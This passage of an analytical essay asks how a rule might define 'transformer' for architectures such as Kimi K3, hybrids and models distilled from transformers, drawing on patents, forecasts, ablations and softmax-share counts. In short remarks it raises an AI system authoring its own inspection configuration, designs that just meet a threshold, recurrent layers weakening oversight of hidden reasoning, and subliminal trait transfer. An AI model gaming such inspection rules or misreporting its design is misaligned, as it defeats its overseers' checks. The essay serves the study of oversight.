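| Mamba-3 | no | no | no | yes, if masked attention without a softmax counts |
| Standard Mamba-2 | no | no | no | no |

The loosest list gives the strangest results because it depends partly on feed-forward blocks, which don't affect how a model retains information from earlier tokens. Standard Mamba-2 fails because it lacks separate feed-forward blocks, while Mamba-3, which has them, might pass. Adding them to Mamba-2 might let it pass too, even with its recurrent layers unchanged.

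The two middle lists specify softmax, which avoids arguments about the word "attention". One requires it in every layer, which excludes K3 and all the other hybrids with linear layers. The other requires it in at least one layer, so a 64-layer model with one softmax layer and 63 linear ones would qualify.

### A list written for precision

Phuong and Hutter came closer than most to a formal definition. Because nobody seemed to have published exact pseudocode for any transformer, they wrote the algorithms for a GPT model, including its training and use, in fewer than 50 lines. Their building blocks are token embeddings, position embeddings, attention with one or more heads, layer normalization and the final step that turns a vector into probabilities. The complete models also have feed-forward blocks and residual additions.

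"Formal Algorithms for Transformers" includes the softmax in its attention algorithm, so linear attention does not match it. The paper's introduction describes transformers more broadly, as "deep feed-forward artificial neural networks with a (self)attention mechanism". "Feed-forward" here means that the network has no recurrent loop. The same linear-attention weights can run in parallel or as a recurrence, so this description does not settle whether a linear-attention model is a transformer.

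In practice, Phuong and Hutter used the term "transformer" broadly, applying it to encoder-only models, decoder-only models, and Gato, a DeepMind model that can play Atari games and control a robotic arm. They described GPT-3 as identical to GPT-2 except that it is larger and has sparse attention. They offered their pseudocode as a template that other researchers could adapt to describe new variants, so it was not meant to determine when a variant stops being a transformer.

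Position encoding shows why it is difficult to define a transformer by a list of parts. Phuong and Hutter include it because attention otherwise treats a text as a "bag of words", with no information about word order. K3 has no position encoding and gets that information from its recurrent layers, so a list that required position encoding would exclude K3. The list could name functions instead of parts, but then somebody would have to decide whether Kimi Delta Attention performs the function of softmax attention, which is the original problem.

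Defining a transformer as the 2017 model "with minor modifications" also wouldn't help much. Phuong and Hutter complained that many papers describe a model only as a change to an earlier one, without describing the change or the earlier model exactly.

### How an EU form and a wager use the word

Official texts can be vaguer. Companies that sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) agree to document the general-purpose models they put on the EU market, and may use its *Model Documentation Form* to do so. The form has an entry for a general description of the architecture, "e.g. a transformer architecture", with a recommended length of 20 words.

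A provider could give a useful answer in twenty words by describing K3 as a "decoder-only hybrid with 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers, 24 gated latent-attention layers, mixture-of-experts feed-forward blocks, attention residuals, no position encoding". But it could also copy the form's own example, "a transformer architecture", which describes Llama 3 equally well. Signatories must update their documentation when something relevant changes. K3.1 Pro replaced all 24 latent layers with sparse ones, but a provider that had used the form's example would not need to correct that entry.

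This does little harm on the EU's form, which only collects information. No permission depends on the word "transformer", and other entries describe the design in more detail and name any parent models. If the example rule accepted the same entry as proof of compliance, the designer's choice of words would decide whether the model complied.

A public bet between two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, comes closer to the example rule because its outcome depends on what counts as a transformer. Rush wrote *The Annotated Transformer*, a guide that explains the 2017 paper alongside working code. The bet existed by October 2022, when it was listed in the notes to an interview with him (Potts (2022), *Podcast episode*). Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a question on a forecasting site, quotes the proposition, which says that "a Transformer-like model" will still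 lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 but does not define "Transformer-like".

A trader on Manifold soon asked whether mixture-of-experts models count, and complained that the wager's page had no details. Another said they had asked Rush, who replied in effect that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are transformers. Taken literally, this would exclude K3, whose experts are small feed-forward networks without attention. Rush presumably meant that a model is still a transformer if its feed-forward block is split into experts.

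A third question was about Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers. One trader answered that it would count if the parts added to the transformer were ones that would not be breakthroughs on their own, such as a document lookup system. This doesn't settle whether Jamba counts, because much of the disagreement is about whether Mamba is a breakthrough.

The wager will be settled on 1 January 2027. The proposition's probability on Manifold was 64% at one point, while the forecast from 19 people on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) was 98%. The definitions can't easily explain the gap, because Manifold's "Transformer-like" is the broader term and should have the higher probability. The two forecasts may come from different dates.

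### Forecasters who wrote their own definitions

Other forecasting questions have more explicit criteria, but the criteria contradict each other. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, where SOTA means state of the art, resolves yes if the leading model is still "recognizable as a transformer with modifications", and no if its architecture differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. A linear-attention model could satisfy both conditions, because it has the heads, residual stream and feed-forward blocks of a transformer, and Katharopoulos and colleagues showed that it is also a recurrent network. A user asked whether Mamba is a transformer and got no clear reply.

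Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* has the longest parts list. It requires multi-head self-attention, feed-forward networks and positional encoding, followed by a long list of permitted changes. These include "kernelized attention" (the kind of linear attention that Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed) and recurrent layers combined with self-attention. The list permits other methods of position encoding but does not cover omitting it.

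Read literally, this list excludes K3, which has softmax layers but no position encoding, and includes a model with linear attention in every layer if it has position vectors. The author was probably trying to be permissive and would probably count K3. But the example shows that a list can require position encoding, which hardly matters, without specifying the kind of attention, which does.

Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, by contrast, counts a "significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as meaningfully different from a transformer, but not mixture of experts. About three quarters of K3's layers are recurrent, so it is plausibly such a fusion, although the longer list permits combining recurrent layers with self-attention.

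Forecasters can tolerate these disagreements because each question has someone to settle it. The person who wrote the longer list will use personal judgement to choose the most capable model, then wait for information about its architecture before deciding. An authority that must decide before a successor is trained would need someone to make that judgement and access to the design.

### A patent as a parts list

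Patent courts have long dealt with rivals who copy an invention and swap one part. A patent ends with numbered claims, each listing the elements of an invention. A product literally infringes a claim only if it has every element listed. Under the usual claim wording, adding parts does not avoid infringement, so a hybrid could infringe a claim to an attention layer no matter how many Mamba layers surrounded it.

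Google's transformer patent family includes US 10,452,978 and a July 2020 continuation, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), whose abstract describes an encoder with self-attention. An abstract does not set a patent's legal scope, but a similar hypothetical claim is enough to show how the law would treat later designs. Suppose the claim lists an encoder, a self-attention layer that uses queries, keys and values to compute an output for each position, and a decoder that receives the encoder's results.

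A model such as GPT-2 has no encoder, so it would fall outside the literal claim. Google also applied to patent models without an encoder in Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*, and received a patent with the same title in January 2024. The application includes a claim that adds mixture-of-experts layers. This suggests that a parts list needs new versions as designs change, even when the lawyers who draft it have a strong incentive to make it broad. It does not prove that Google thought its earlier claims too narrow, since companies file extra patents for many reasons.

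US courts can also extend a claim beyond its literal words, under the doctrine of equivalents. The Supreme Court did so in *Graver Tank v. Linde* (1950), where a rival's welding material used manganese instead of magnesium. A substitute is equivalent if it performs substantially the same function, in substantially the same way, to obtain the same result. In *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997), the Court required courts to make this comparison separately for each element of the claim and to judge equivalence as of the time of the infringement, so a technique invented after the patent can still be equivalent.

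Latent attention would pass easily. It has the same function as multi-head attention and performs it in the same way, with a softmax over scores. Apart from how it handles positions, the result is also the same, because a latent layer is a restricted multi-head layer. Google might not even need the doctrine, because the layer still has queries, keys and values.

For linear attention, everything depends on how the claim describes the attention layer. If the claim requires only that the layer use queries, keys and values to compute an output, plain linear attention meets it literally. If the claim requires softmax weights, the comparison looks like this:

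| | Linear attention compared with softmax attention |
|---|---|
| Function | Same: it brings information from earlier tokens to the current one |
| Way | Disputed: it also matches queries with keys, but adds all tokens into one matrix and has no softmax |
| Result | Similar on most text, worse when the model must retrieve a rare item from far back |

Google would describe the "way" as weighting values by how well their keys match a query, which covers both designs, while the rival would describe it as keeping every token and choosing among them, which covers only softmax attention. The rival seems to have the better argument, because the difference in storage also explains the difference in recall. Prior inventions would also help the rival, because a patent owner can't use the doctrine to claim what was already known, and the equivalent design Schlag and colleagues identified dates from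 the early 1990s.

The example rule could borrow the doctrine by permitting "transformers and their equivalents". This would deal sensibly with root-mean-square normalization, latent attention and K3's missing position encoding. However, it would reverse the incentives. A company accused of infringement tries to show that its product differs from the invention, while a designer under the example rule would try to show that its model is equivalent to a transformer. The broader the description of what attention does, the more the designer could build. Similarly, Baek notes in *Claiming the Attention Layer* that a patent can secure broader coverage by describing what a transformer does instead of how it does it.

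The "result" would also need a new meaning, because the example rule is about how well researchers can inspect token mixers, and two mixers can differ in this even if they give equally good translations. The authority would have to judge equivalence before anyone trained the model, whereas courts do so after the fact, often with a jury and opposing experts.

### What an inspector can check

A plain list is much easier to apply. Developers of open models publish the weights with a configuration file that gives details such as the number of layers, the number of heads and the type of token mixer. K3.1 Pro's configuration, for example, includes the limit on how many tokens its sparse layers can select. An inspector can compare such a file with a list in minutes, without judging whether the model is safe, and two inspectors should reach the same answer. The designer can make the same comparison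 before training starts, when changing the architecture is still cheap.

The configuration file is only as reliable as its author, who under the example rule may be the AI system whose design is being inspected. The weights provide a partial check, because they can reveal parts that the configuration omits. For example, a Kimi Delta Attention layer has extra matrices that compute its decay and write strength, and a mixture-of-experts block has a separate set of matrices for each expert.

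The softmax has no weights of its own. The linear attention that Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed uses the same query, key, value and output matrices as softmax attention but replaces the softmax with a fixed function, so the two layers can have weight files of identical shape. Sliding windows and rotary encoding add no weights either. To find out which token mixer a model uses, an inspector has to read the code or run the weights in a trusted implementation of softmax attention, where weights trained for linear attention should predict text badly.

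## Classifying hybrids by their share of softmax layers

A parts list that names softmax attention has to require it either in every layer or in at least one. A minimum share falls between the two. The example rule could define a transformer as a model in which at least 20% of the token mixers use softmax attention. Checking this takes only counting and division, but people can get very different shares for the same model.

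### What to divide by

Raschka describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano as having 52 blocks: 23 Mamba-2 blocks, 23 mixture-of-experts feed-forward blocks and 6 attention blocks. Attention therefore makes up about 12% of all blocks (6 ÷ 52), but about 21% of the token mixers, which are the Mamba-2 and attention blocks (6 ÷ 29). The model would meet a 20% minimum only if the share is calculated from the token mixers.

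Counting only token mixers makes more sense, because feed-forward blocks don't move information between positions. If they counted, an ordinary transformer with one feed-forward block per attention layer would have a share of only 50%. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculated both shares for 60 released hybrids and found that they ranked the models in nearly the same order. The choice therefore matters little for ranking models, but it can determine whether a model near a fixed threshold meets it.

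An authority could also count memory instead of layers. The version of the example model with 48 linear and 16 grouped-query layers has a softmax share of 25%, but its softmax layers use most of the memory on all but short texts:

| Tokens of context | Softmax layers | Linear layers | Softmax share of memory |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,536 | 96 MiB | 96 MiB | 50% |
| 4,096 | 256 MiB | 96 MiB | 73% |
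| 131,072 | 8,192 MiB | 96 MiB | 99% |

By this measure, the same weights could satisfy the rule on a long prompt but not on a short one. A designer could also raise the share by storing keys and values less efficiently.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

In Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 token mixers (26%) are latent-attention layers. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro 100 days later. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. K3.1 Pro uses sparse attention in those 24 layers, so its share of softmax layers is 26% if sparse softmax attention counts and zero if only full softmax attention counts.

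On texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the sparse layers can select every token, so they can do the same work as full attention. With about a million tokens of context, they select one token in 512, though Raschka notes that the others remain available.

The table counts softmax layers in three ways. The middle column includes a layer if its softmax can attend to any earlier token, even if it uses only some of them.

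| Model | Any softmax attention | Access to the whole text | Full softmax attention only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 17% | 17% |
| Example model, a window in every layer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 26% | 26% | 0% |

With a 20% minimum, the strictest count would include K3, in which recurrent layers do most of the mixing, and exclude DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 4, which have no recurrent layers. Few people would want that result from a rule about transformers. The middle count treats K3 and K3.1 Pro alike but still excludes Gemma 4. The first count comes closest to how engineers use the word "transformer", though it gives a 100% share to a model that discards everything older than its window.

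People rarely check a hybrid's share of softmax layers before calling it a transformer, unless a rule requires it. For example, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists K3's architecture as a "Mixture-of-experts transformer".

### Hybrids without an obvious layer count

Each of the 36 layers in the smallest version of Falcon-H1 has both a softmax attention path and a Mamba-2 path. The model's softmax share is 100% if every layer containing softmax attention counts as a softmax layer, and 50% if each path counts separately. Counting heads or weights would give other figures. Chen and colleagues warn that the shares of such models are not directly comparable with those of models that alternate whole layers.

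Another choice was how to count layers that use the same KV cache, as several do in designs such as YOCO. The classification counted the stored cache once, which gives YOCO a very low share of softmax layers even though the model can still look up any earlier token.

Models that switch mixers from token to token are even harder to classify. Oryx used softmax attention for about a quarter of the text chunks during training, but only for the end of each text in one test. An operator could also use it for the whole text or not at all. The softmax share would differ in each case even though the weights are the same, so the authority would have to regulate how people run the model as well as how they build it.

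### What the softmax layers do in a hybrid

These difficulties might be worth tolerating if the share measured how much a model relies on softmax attention. Researchers can test whether it does by ablation, which means switching off one component of a trained model and measuring how much its performance drops.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) ablates components of two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 softmax layers, while Falcon-H1-0.5B has both softmax attention and a state-space mixer in each of its 36 layers.

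| | Intact | Softmax attention off | Linear or state-space part off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5, perplexity | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1, perplexity | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |
| Qwen3.5, MMLU | 48.9% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Falcon-H1, MMLU | 56.8% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

With either component removed, both models do no better than guessing on MMLU, and their school mathematics scores fall to zero or nearly zero. Perplexity rises much more without the linear or state-space component than without softmax attention, so the former seems to contribute more to ordinary text prediction.

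The gap in Qwen3.5 is less informative than it looks, because switching off the linear part removes three times as many layers as switching off the softmax part, including the first layer, which matters a great deal. When Borobia and colleagues removed six layers at random in each of five runs, perplexity was 204,370 in the run that removed the first layer and averaged 350 in the other four. Removing the six softmax layers gave 625, so they matter more than six typical layers but far less than a set that includes the first. In Qwen3.5, the procedure also removed the feed-forward block of each layer it switched off. Nobody retrained the models afterwards, so the results show what these models rely on, but a model trained without the missing part might do much better.

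Falcon-H1 has the larger softmax share by either count, yet its perplexity rises only about threefold without softmax attention, compared with 82-fold in Qwen3.5. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models*, found the same contrast in generated text. They switched off softmax attention, let each model write two tokens, and checked whether the intact model would have chosen the same two. The tokens matched 68% of the time for Falcon-H1, 59% for a version of it with about 3 billion parameters, and only 3.8% for Qwen3.5. The missing feed-forward blocks probably exaggerate the difference, but the results still give no reason to think that a higher share means greater reliance on softmax attention.

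Retrieval depends much more clearly on softmax attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a fact in up to 4,096 tokens of filler and asked three hybrids to find it: Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of Google's RecurrentGemma. With softmax attention off, all three scored zero, even when the prompt repeated the whole text. Jamba still did fairly well on GLUE, a set of basic language tests, losing about 7 points, but it lost about 42 on MMLU. The recurrent layers therefore still worked, but they had not learned to retrieve the fact. Recurrent models without attention can retrieve some items, so the failure probably reflects how hybrids divide the work between layers during training.

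Jamba also needed only part of its softmax attention. Michalak and Abreu report near-perfect retrieval with 5 of the 32 heads active in each attention layer, and an MMLU score only 6 points below normal. Attention layers make up 4 of Jamba's 32 layers, so those heads amount to about 2% of its mixing capacity if every layer counts equally. The exact number of heads is uncertain, because they write elsewhere that accuracy falls to zero at six. RecurrentGemma complicates the count further because its softmax layers attend to only the last 2,048 tokens. The model needs these layers for retrieval, but a rule that required access to the whole text would exclude them.

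*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports a similar result for models that keep selected attention heads and replace the rest with state-space heads. Keeping the ten heads most important for retrieval raised the score on one lookup test from 13.2% to 99%, and on a document-extraction test from 27.7% to 71.1%. The paper concludes that many hybrids have considerably more attention than they need. A few well-chosen heads can apparently improve recall more than many layers placed at regular intervals, but a minimum share does not account for how well the heads were chosen.

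### A survey of released models

Chen and colleagues surveyed 140 models released between July 2023 and May 2026. They counted only layers with global attention, which made up some but not all of the layers in 61 models. The share ranged from 3% to 50%, with a median of about 17%, and 57% of these models had a share between one twelfth and one quarter. Five of the six hybrids from 2026 had a share of exactly one quarter.

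The clustering is real but easy to overstate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the limits of the range after looking at the data. The range contains 3.4 times as many models as it would if shares were spread evenly between zero and 100%, but only 1.45 times as many as it would if they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The category is also broader than the usual meaning of "hybrid", since it includes Command A, which uses softmax attention in every layer, with some layers global and others limited to sliding windows.

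Alongside the survey, Chen and colleagues propose that capable models will converge on designs that combine a fixed-size state with a store that grows with the text. The survey can't establish this, because developers might choose the same designs just to save memory. Chen and colleagues call the industry trend a conjecture and base their main claim on theory and small experiments.

In one experiment, a recurrent model with a state of 64 numbers failed 99.4% of the time when it had to recall one of 128 stored items. Adding one global attention layer reduced the error to almost zero after enough training, but adding a layer with a 32-token window hardly helped. The result is consistent with the copying bound, but these models had about a million parameters or fewer, so it is weak evidence of how big the effect would be in a large model.

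Even if the hypothesis is correct, it doesn't support a threshold of 20% or 25%. Under the theory, a model needs some memory that grows with the text, and the share of global layers affects how fast that memory grows, so the important difference is between having no global layers and having a few. Concerns about hidden reasoning don't support such a threshold either, because a single delta-rule layer is enough to weaken the monitoring argument.

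### Designs just above the threshold

Any minimum gives designers a reason to build models that only just meet it. Suppose the example model has 8 softmax layers and 56 linear ones, a share of 12.5%, and the rule requires 20%. The designer could add six softmax layers with a window of one token, which makes 14 softmax layers out of 70, or exactly 20%. A softmax over one score always gives a weight of 1, so these layers only pass on the current token's value. They would count as softmax attention under any literal reading of the rule, even though they move no information between positions.

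The authority could close this gap by requiring access to the whole text, but that would exclude models such as Gemma 4. The designer could then add global layers with a single tiny head. With keys and values of 16 numbers each, such a layer would store 64 bytes per token, compared with 4,096 for each of the model's ordinary softmax layers. An AI system searching for the most efficient permitted design might choose these layers without intending to evade the rule.

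A threshold of one quarter would cause a different problem, because many models are already at or near it. The largest Qwen3.5 model has 15 softmax layers out of 60, exactly 25%. K3 has an extra softmax layer at the end, which raises its share from 25% to 25.8%. A rule requiring "at least a quarter" would include both models, "more than a quarter" would include only K3, and "at least 26%" would include neither. Choosing the number therefore amounts to deciding whether current hybrids should count as transformers, and the authority might do better to debate that question directly.

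Supporters of a threshold can reply that it is easy to check and revise. Chen and colleagues found the layer counts for 90% of their models in configuration files or explicit statements in papers, and they ask developers to publish the share routinely. If somebody exploits one-token windows, the authority can change the definition, as tax authorities do to close a loophole.

This is a good argument for using the share as a first filter, but the filter works less well for closed models. When Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max without disclosing its attention layout, Chen and colleagues could only predict a share, most likely a quarter. Anyone revising the definition would also have to decide what happens to models that passed under the old one. K3.1 Pro shows that a developer can replace all of a model's full-attention layers within a few months.

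An ablation test could help detect softmax layers that serve only to meet the minimum, but the authority could run it only after training. A drop in performance would not prove that the softmax matters, because Borobia and colleagues' random removals show that taking out almost any group of layers does damage. The test would therefore have to switch off only the attention and leave the feed-forward blocks in place.

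## Models converted or distilled from transformers

Tests based on a model's components or its share of softmax attention depend only on the finished model. A lineage test would instead count a model as a transformer if it was derived from one. Developers can now convert a trained transformer into a recurrent model with a tiny fraction of the original training compute, so a model without any softmax attention may still be derived from a transformer.

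### How a conversion works

To replace all the softmax attention in the example model with Gated DeltaNet, a developer first copies the weights. The embeddings and feed-forward blocks carry over unchanged, and so do the query, key, value and output matrices, because linear attention uses the same four. Gated DeltaNet also needs a decay and a write strength for each head, which require two small new matrices per layer. If the feed-forward blocks widen their vectors fourfold, as in the 2017 model, each layer of the multi-head version has about 805 million weights, and the new matrices add about 1 million, or 0.13%. Many conversions also put a gate on the layer's output, and a full-sized gate would raise the share of new weights to about 8%.

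The copied matrices don't yet suit the new layers, because the original model learned them for use with a softmax. The developer therefore trains each new layer to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces. For an input $x$ to layer $\ell$, training reduces

$$\left\| \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x) - \mathrm{New}_\ell(x) \right\|^2$$

All layers can learn this at the same time, each on its own. When they run together, however, their small remaining errors add up, so the developer then trains the whole model to match the original's probabilities for the next token. This is distillation, with the original as the teacher and the converted model as the student. The usual measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

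$$D = \sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{p_{\text{student}}(y)}$$

If the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the student gives each 0.5, $D$ is about 0.19. $D$ is zero when the two models agree. Some developers finish by training the student on longer texts.

### What conversions keep, and what they cost

In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) used the correspondence between attention and state-space models to replace attention layers in Llama 3 with Mamba layers. They used Llama 3's query matrix to compute Mamba's $C$, its key matrix for $B$, and its value matrix for the input, and trained new parameters for the decay and step size. They froze the feed-forward blocks, assuming that these hold most of the model's knowledge. They replaced half of the attention layers first, then brought the total to three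 quarters. After 20 billion tokens of training, the model with a quarter of its attention layers left did about as well as the original on chat tests.

Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, added an initial stage. Mamba-2 can be written as a table of weights between tokens, like attention, so they first trained each new layer to match the teacher's table. They used this method, called MOHAWK, to convert Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 3 billion tokens. The converted model beat earlier Mamba models of similar size but not Phi-1.5. A hybrid that kept 4 of the 24 attention layers came closer, averaging 66.0% against Phi-1.5's 67.2%.

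*LoLCATs* (2024) trains fewer parameters in the last stage by using LoRA, which leaves the original matrices fixed and trains small additions to them. The paper applies this approach to Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time, and keeps softmax attention within a sliding window alongside linear attention.

In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) replaced all the softmax attention in Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters with layers based on RWKV. RWKV is a family of recurrent designs whose seventh version updates its state much as the delta rule does. The conversion took 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of what the teachers were trained on. They put the cost for the largest model at under $2,000. Converting a 7-billion-parameter model took about seven hours on eight processors.

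Goldstein and colleagues also tried matching the attention tables first, as MOHAWK does, and found that it neither saved time nor lowered the final loss. The choice of replacement layer mattered much more. Their converted 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% on MMLU with the RWKV-7 layers and 54.9% with plain linear attention.

In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used a search to choose which attention layers to keep. They gave every layer of a trained transformer both a softmax path and a linear path, picked paths at random during training, and then tested which layers needed softmax. Only two or three layers needed it for retrieval. Jet-Nemotron-2B, built from Qwen2.5-1.5B, has full attention in two of its 28 layers and sliding-window attention in two more. Nvidia reports that the model generates text about 12 times as fast as Qwen2.5-1.5B with 64,000 tokens of context.

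The table gives MMLU scores before and after conversion. The first four rows come from Goldstein and colleagues' comparison, and the last is Nvidia's own result.

| Conversion | Softmax attention left | Training tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MOHAWK, from Phi-1.5 | none | 3 billion | 41.8% | 24.2% |
| LoLCATs without windows, from Llama 3 8B | none | 40 million | 66.6% | 23.8% |
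| Mamba in the Llama, from Llama 3 8B | a quarter of layers | 20 billion | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| RADLADS, from Qwen2.5 7B | none | 350–700 million | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B, from Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 full and 2 windowed layers | about 400 billion | 59.5% | 60.8% |

The first two conversions did no better than guessing, although MOHAWK had kept over 90% of its teacher's advantage over guessing on easier tests. Jet-Nemotron improved on its parent, but it has half a billion more parameters and had far more additional training than the other conversions, so the new layers may account for little of the improvement.

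### Recall after conversion

Goldstein and colleagues found large losses on longer tasks, although RADLADS looks nearly lossless in that table. On the RULER tests with about 16,000 tokens of context, their converted model scored 16.5% and its teacher 69.7%. Scores on school mathematics fell from 85.9% to 61.4%. They also converted a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. Doubling the answer limit to 2,048 tokens raised the teacher's score on a mathematics test from 41.4% to 59.9%, but raised the converted model's only from 25.9% to 27.6%.

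*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested several published conversions on finding items in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Llamba and QRWKV6 (one of the RADLADS models) have no softmax attention, while the other three models keep some.

| Converted model | Original | After conversion |
|---|---:|---:|
| QRWKV6-7B | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Llamba-3B | 94.1% | 0.7% |
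| HypeNet-5B | 99.9% | 58.0% |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | 99.8% | 67.9% |
| OPAL, from Qwen3-4B | 99.9% | 100.0% |

QRWKV6-7B had kept 65.7% of its teacher's 71.7% on MMLU, in absolute scores, while losing practically all of this kind of recall.

Raje and colleagues attribute the failures partly to ordinary distillation, which trains the student on fixed texts. When the student generates its own text, each mistake also enters its recurrent state and affects everything after it, and the student has never learned to recover. Their method, OPAL, therefore has the student write its own continuations while the teacher scores every token. After 400 million tokens of this training, the student solved 33.3% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with about 17% after the same amount of training on fixed texts.

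The conversion took 3 billion tokens and kept 9 of the 36 softmax layers. But the two models that Raje and colleagues converted kept only 87% and 94% of their teachers' performance on commonsense tests, and 83% and 93% on mathematics. The perfect retrieval score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the training included artificial retrieval tasks. It still shows that conversion need not destroy recall in a hybrid. The copying bound still applies to any model with no growing memory.

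Another of their comparisons is evidence against judging a model by how many of its original weights it kept. They limited three quarters of Qwen3-4B's attention layers to a window of 256 tokens plus four sinks. They describe recovery training only for a different conversion, so this model presumably kept all its original weights, but its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 96.4% to 17.4%. The OPAL version, with new token mixers and retrained weights, scored 92.0%.

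### The same design with and without a transformer parent

Companies have begun to offer conversions as products or demonstrations. In 2025, the start-up Manifest AI converted Qwen3-14B into Brumby-14B, which has no softmax attention. Its layers use a form of linear attention with powers of the dot product as features, much like one term of the exponential series. The company said retraining cost about $4,000.

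Fujitsu's PHOTON architecture reads text as a hierarchy of larger and smaller units of meaning. *A Hierarchical Architecture Achieves Up to 475× Higher Output Tokens per GPU* (2026) introduced it in June, and the figure in the title is for many queries running at once. On 4 December 2026, the company announced a method for converting existing transformers to PHOTON, as Mynavi News reported. Fujitsu converted Laguna S 2.1, a coding model with 118 billion parameters, and Inkling 2 Small, a general model with 594 billion. By Fujitsu's own figures, the converted models process texts of about a million tokens 11.4 and 9.3 times as fast as the originals, respectively, with the same level of accuracy. The Mynavi report gives neither the number of training tokens nor recall scores.

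On the same day, Fujitsu announced a 35-billion-parameter PHOTON model trained from scratch. Under a lineage test, the converted Laguna would count as a transformer and the new model would not, though both use the same architecture. If methods for inspecting models fail on PHOTON's hierarchy, they would presumably fail on both models.

The lineage test also conflicts with the earlier tests by counting a model without softmax attention as a transformer. QRWKV7-7B, one of the RADLADS models, would fail any test that requires softmax attention, but nearly all its weights started as a transformer's weights. The lineage test excludes AliceAI-Foundation-80B, which uses full attention in some layers, because Yandex trained it from scratch. The monitoring argument doesn't support classifying the models this way, because QRWKV7's layers weaken that argument just as delta-rule layers do, whichever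 weights they started from.

*Super Apriel* (2026) stores both attention and linear-recurrence mixers for its layers in one set of weights. An operator can choose among versions with very different shares of softmax attention, all derived from the same transformer teacher.

### What a converted model inherits

The best argument for a lineage test is that converted models do inherit a great deal. Goldstein and colleagues found this out partly through experiments that failed. When they gave the new token mixers random weights instead of copying the old ones, the model came out worse but still reasonable, which suggests that much of its knowledge was in the feed-forward blocks. Freezing those blocks during distillation also reduced performance considerably, so they apparently had to adapt to the new mixers. (Wang, Paliotta and colleagues froze them and still got good results, but their models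 kept some softmax attention.)

Unwanted behaviors can also survive conversion. Goldstein and colleagues converted a Qwen3 model to Softpick, an attention variant meant to prevent attention sinks. The converted model performed about as well as the original on most tests, but it kept the sinks it had learned under softmax attention, even though their usual cause was gone.

A developer can derive a new model from a transformer by copying its weights or by training a randomly initialized network to imitate its outputs. A network trained by imitation may behave like the transformer while working quite differently inside. Both kinds of model would satisfy the lineage test outlined at the beginning, but research on "subliminal learning" suggests that the two methods pass on different things to the new model.

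Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and then have it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. They train a student on the numbers, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats with enthusiasm. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved, under simplifying conditions, that a small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights closer to the teacher, whatever the data.

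Later experiments support the role of shared weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to a direction in the model's internal vectors. The instruction to love cats acts roughly like adding a fixed vector, and the student learns a similar one. Across ten traits, such a vector helped predict text written by the same model much more reliably than text written by the other model tested. When adding the vector directly could not produce a trait, such as a preference for giraffes, the student did not acquire that trait either.

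A student doesn't always acquire exactly the trait its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied preferences for 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, using teachers and students with the same base model. The students' preferences for similar items also rose, often more than the preference the teacher had. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work traced the transfer to a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would write different things. Removing these tokens from training mostly stopped the transfer.

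The cause is still disputed. The paper that describes Cloud and colleagues' set-up attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, the finding may not extend to conversions such as RADLADS, which train all the weights. The effect appeared most reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the paper notes that OpenAI does not disclose how that service works.

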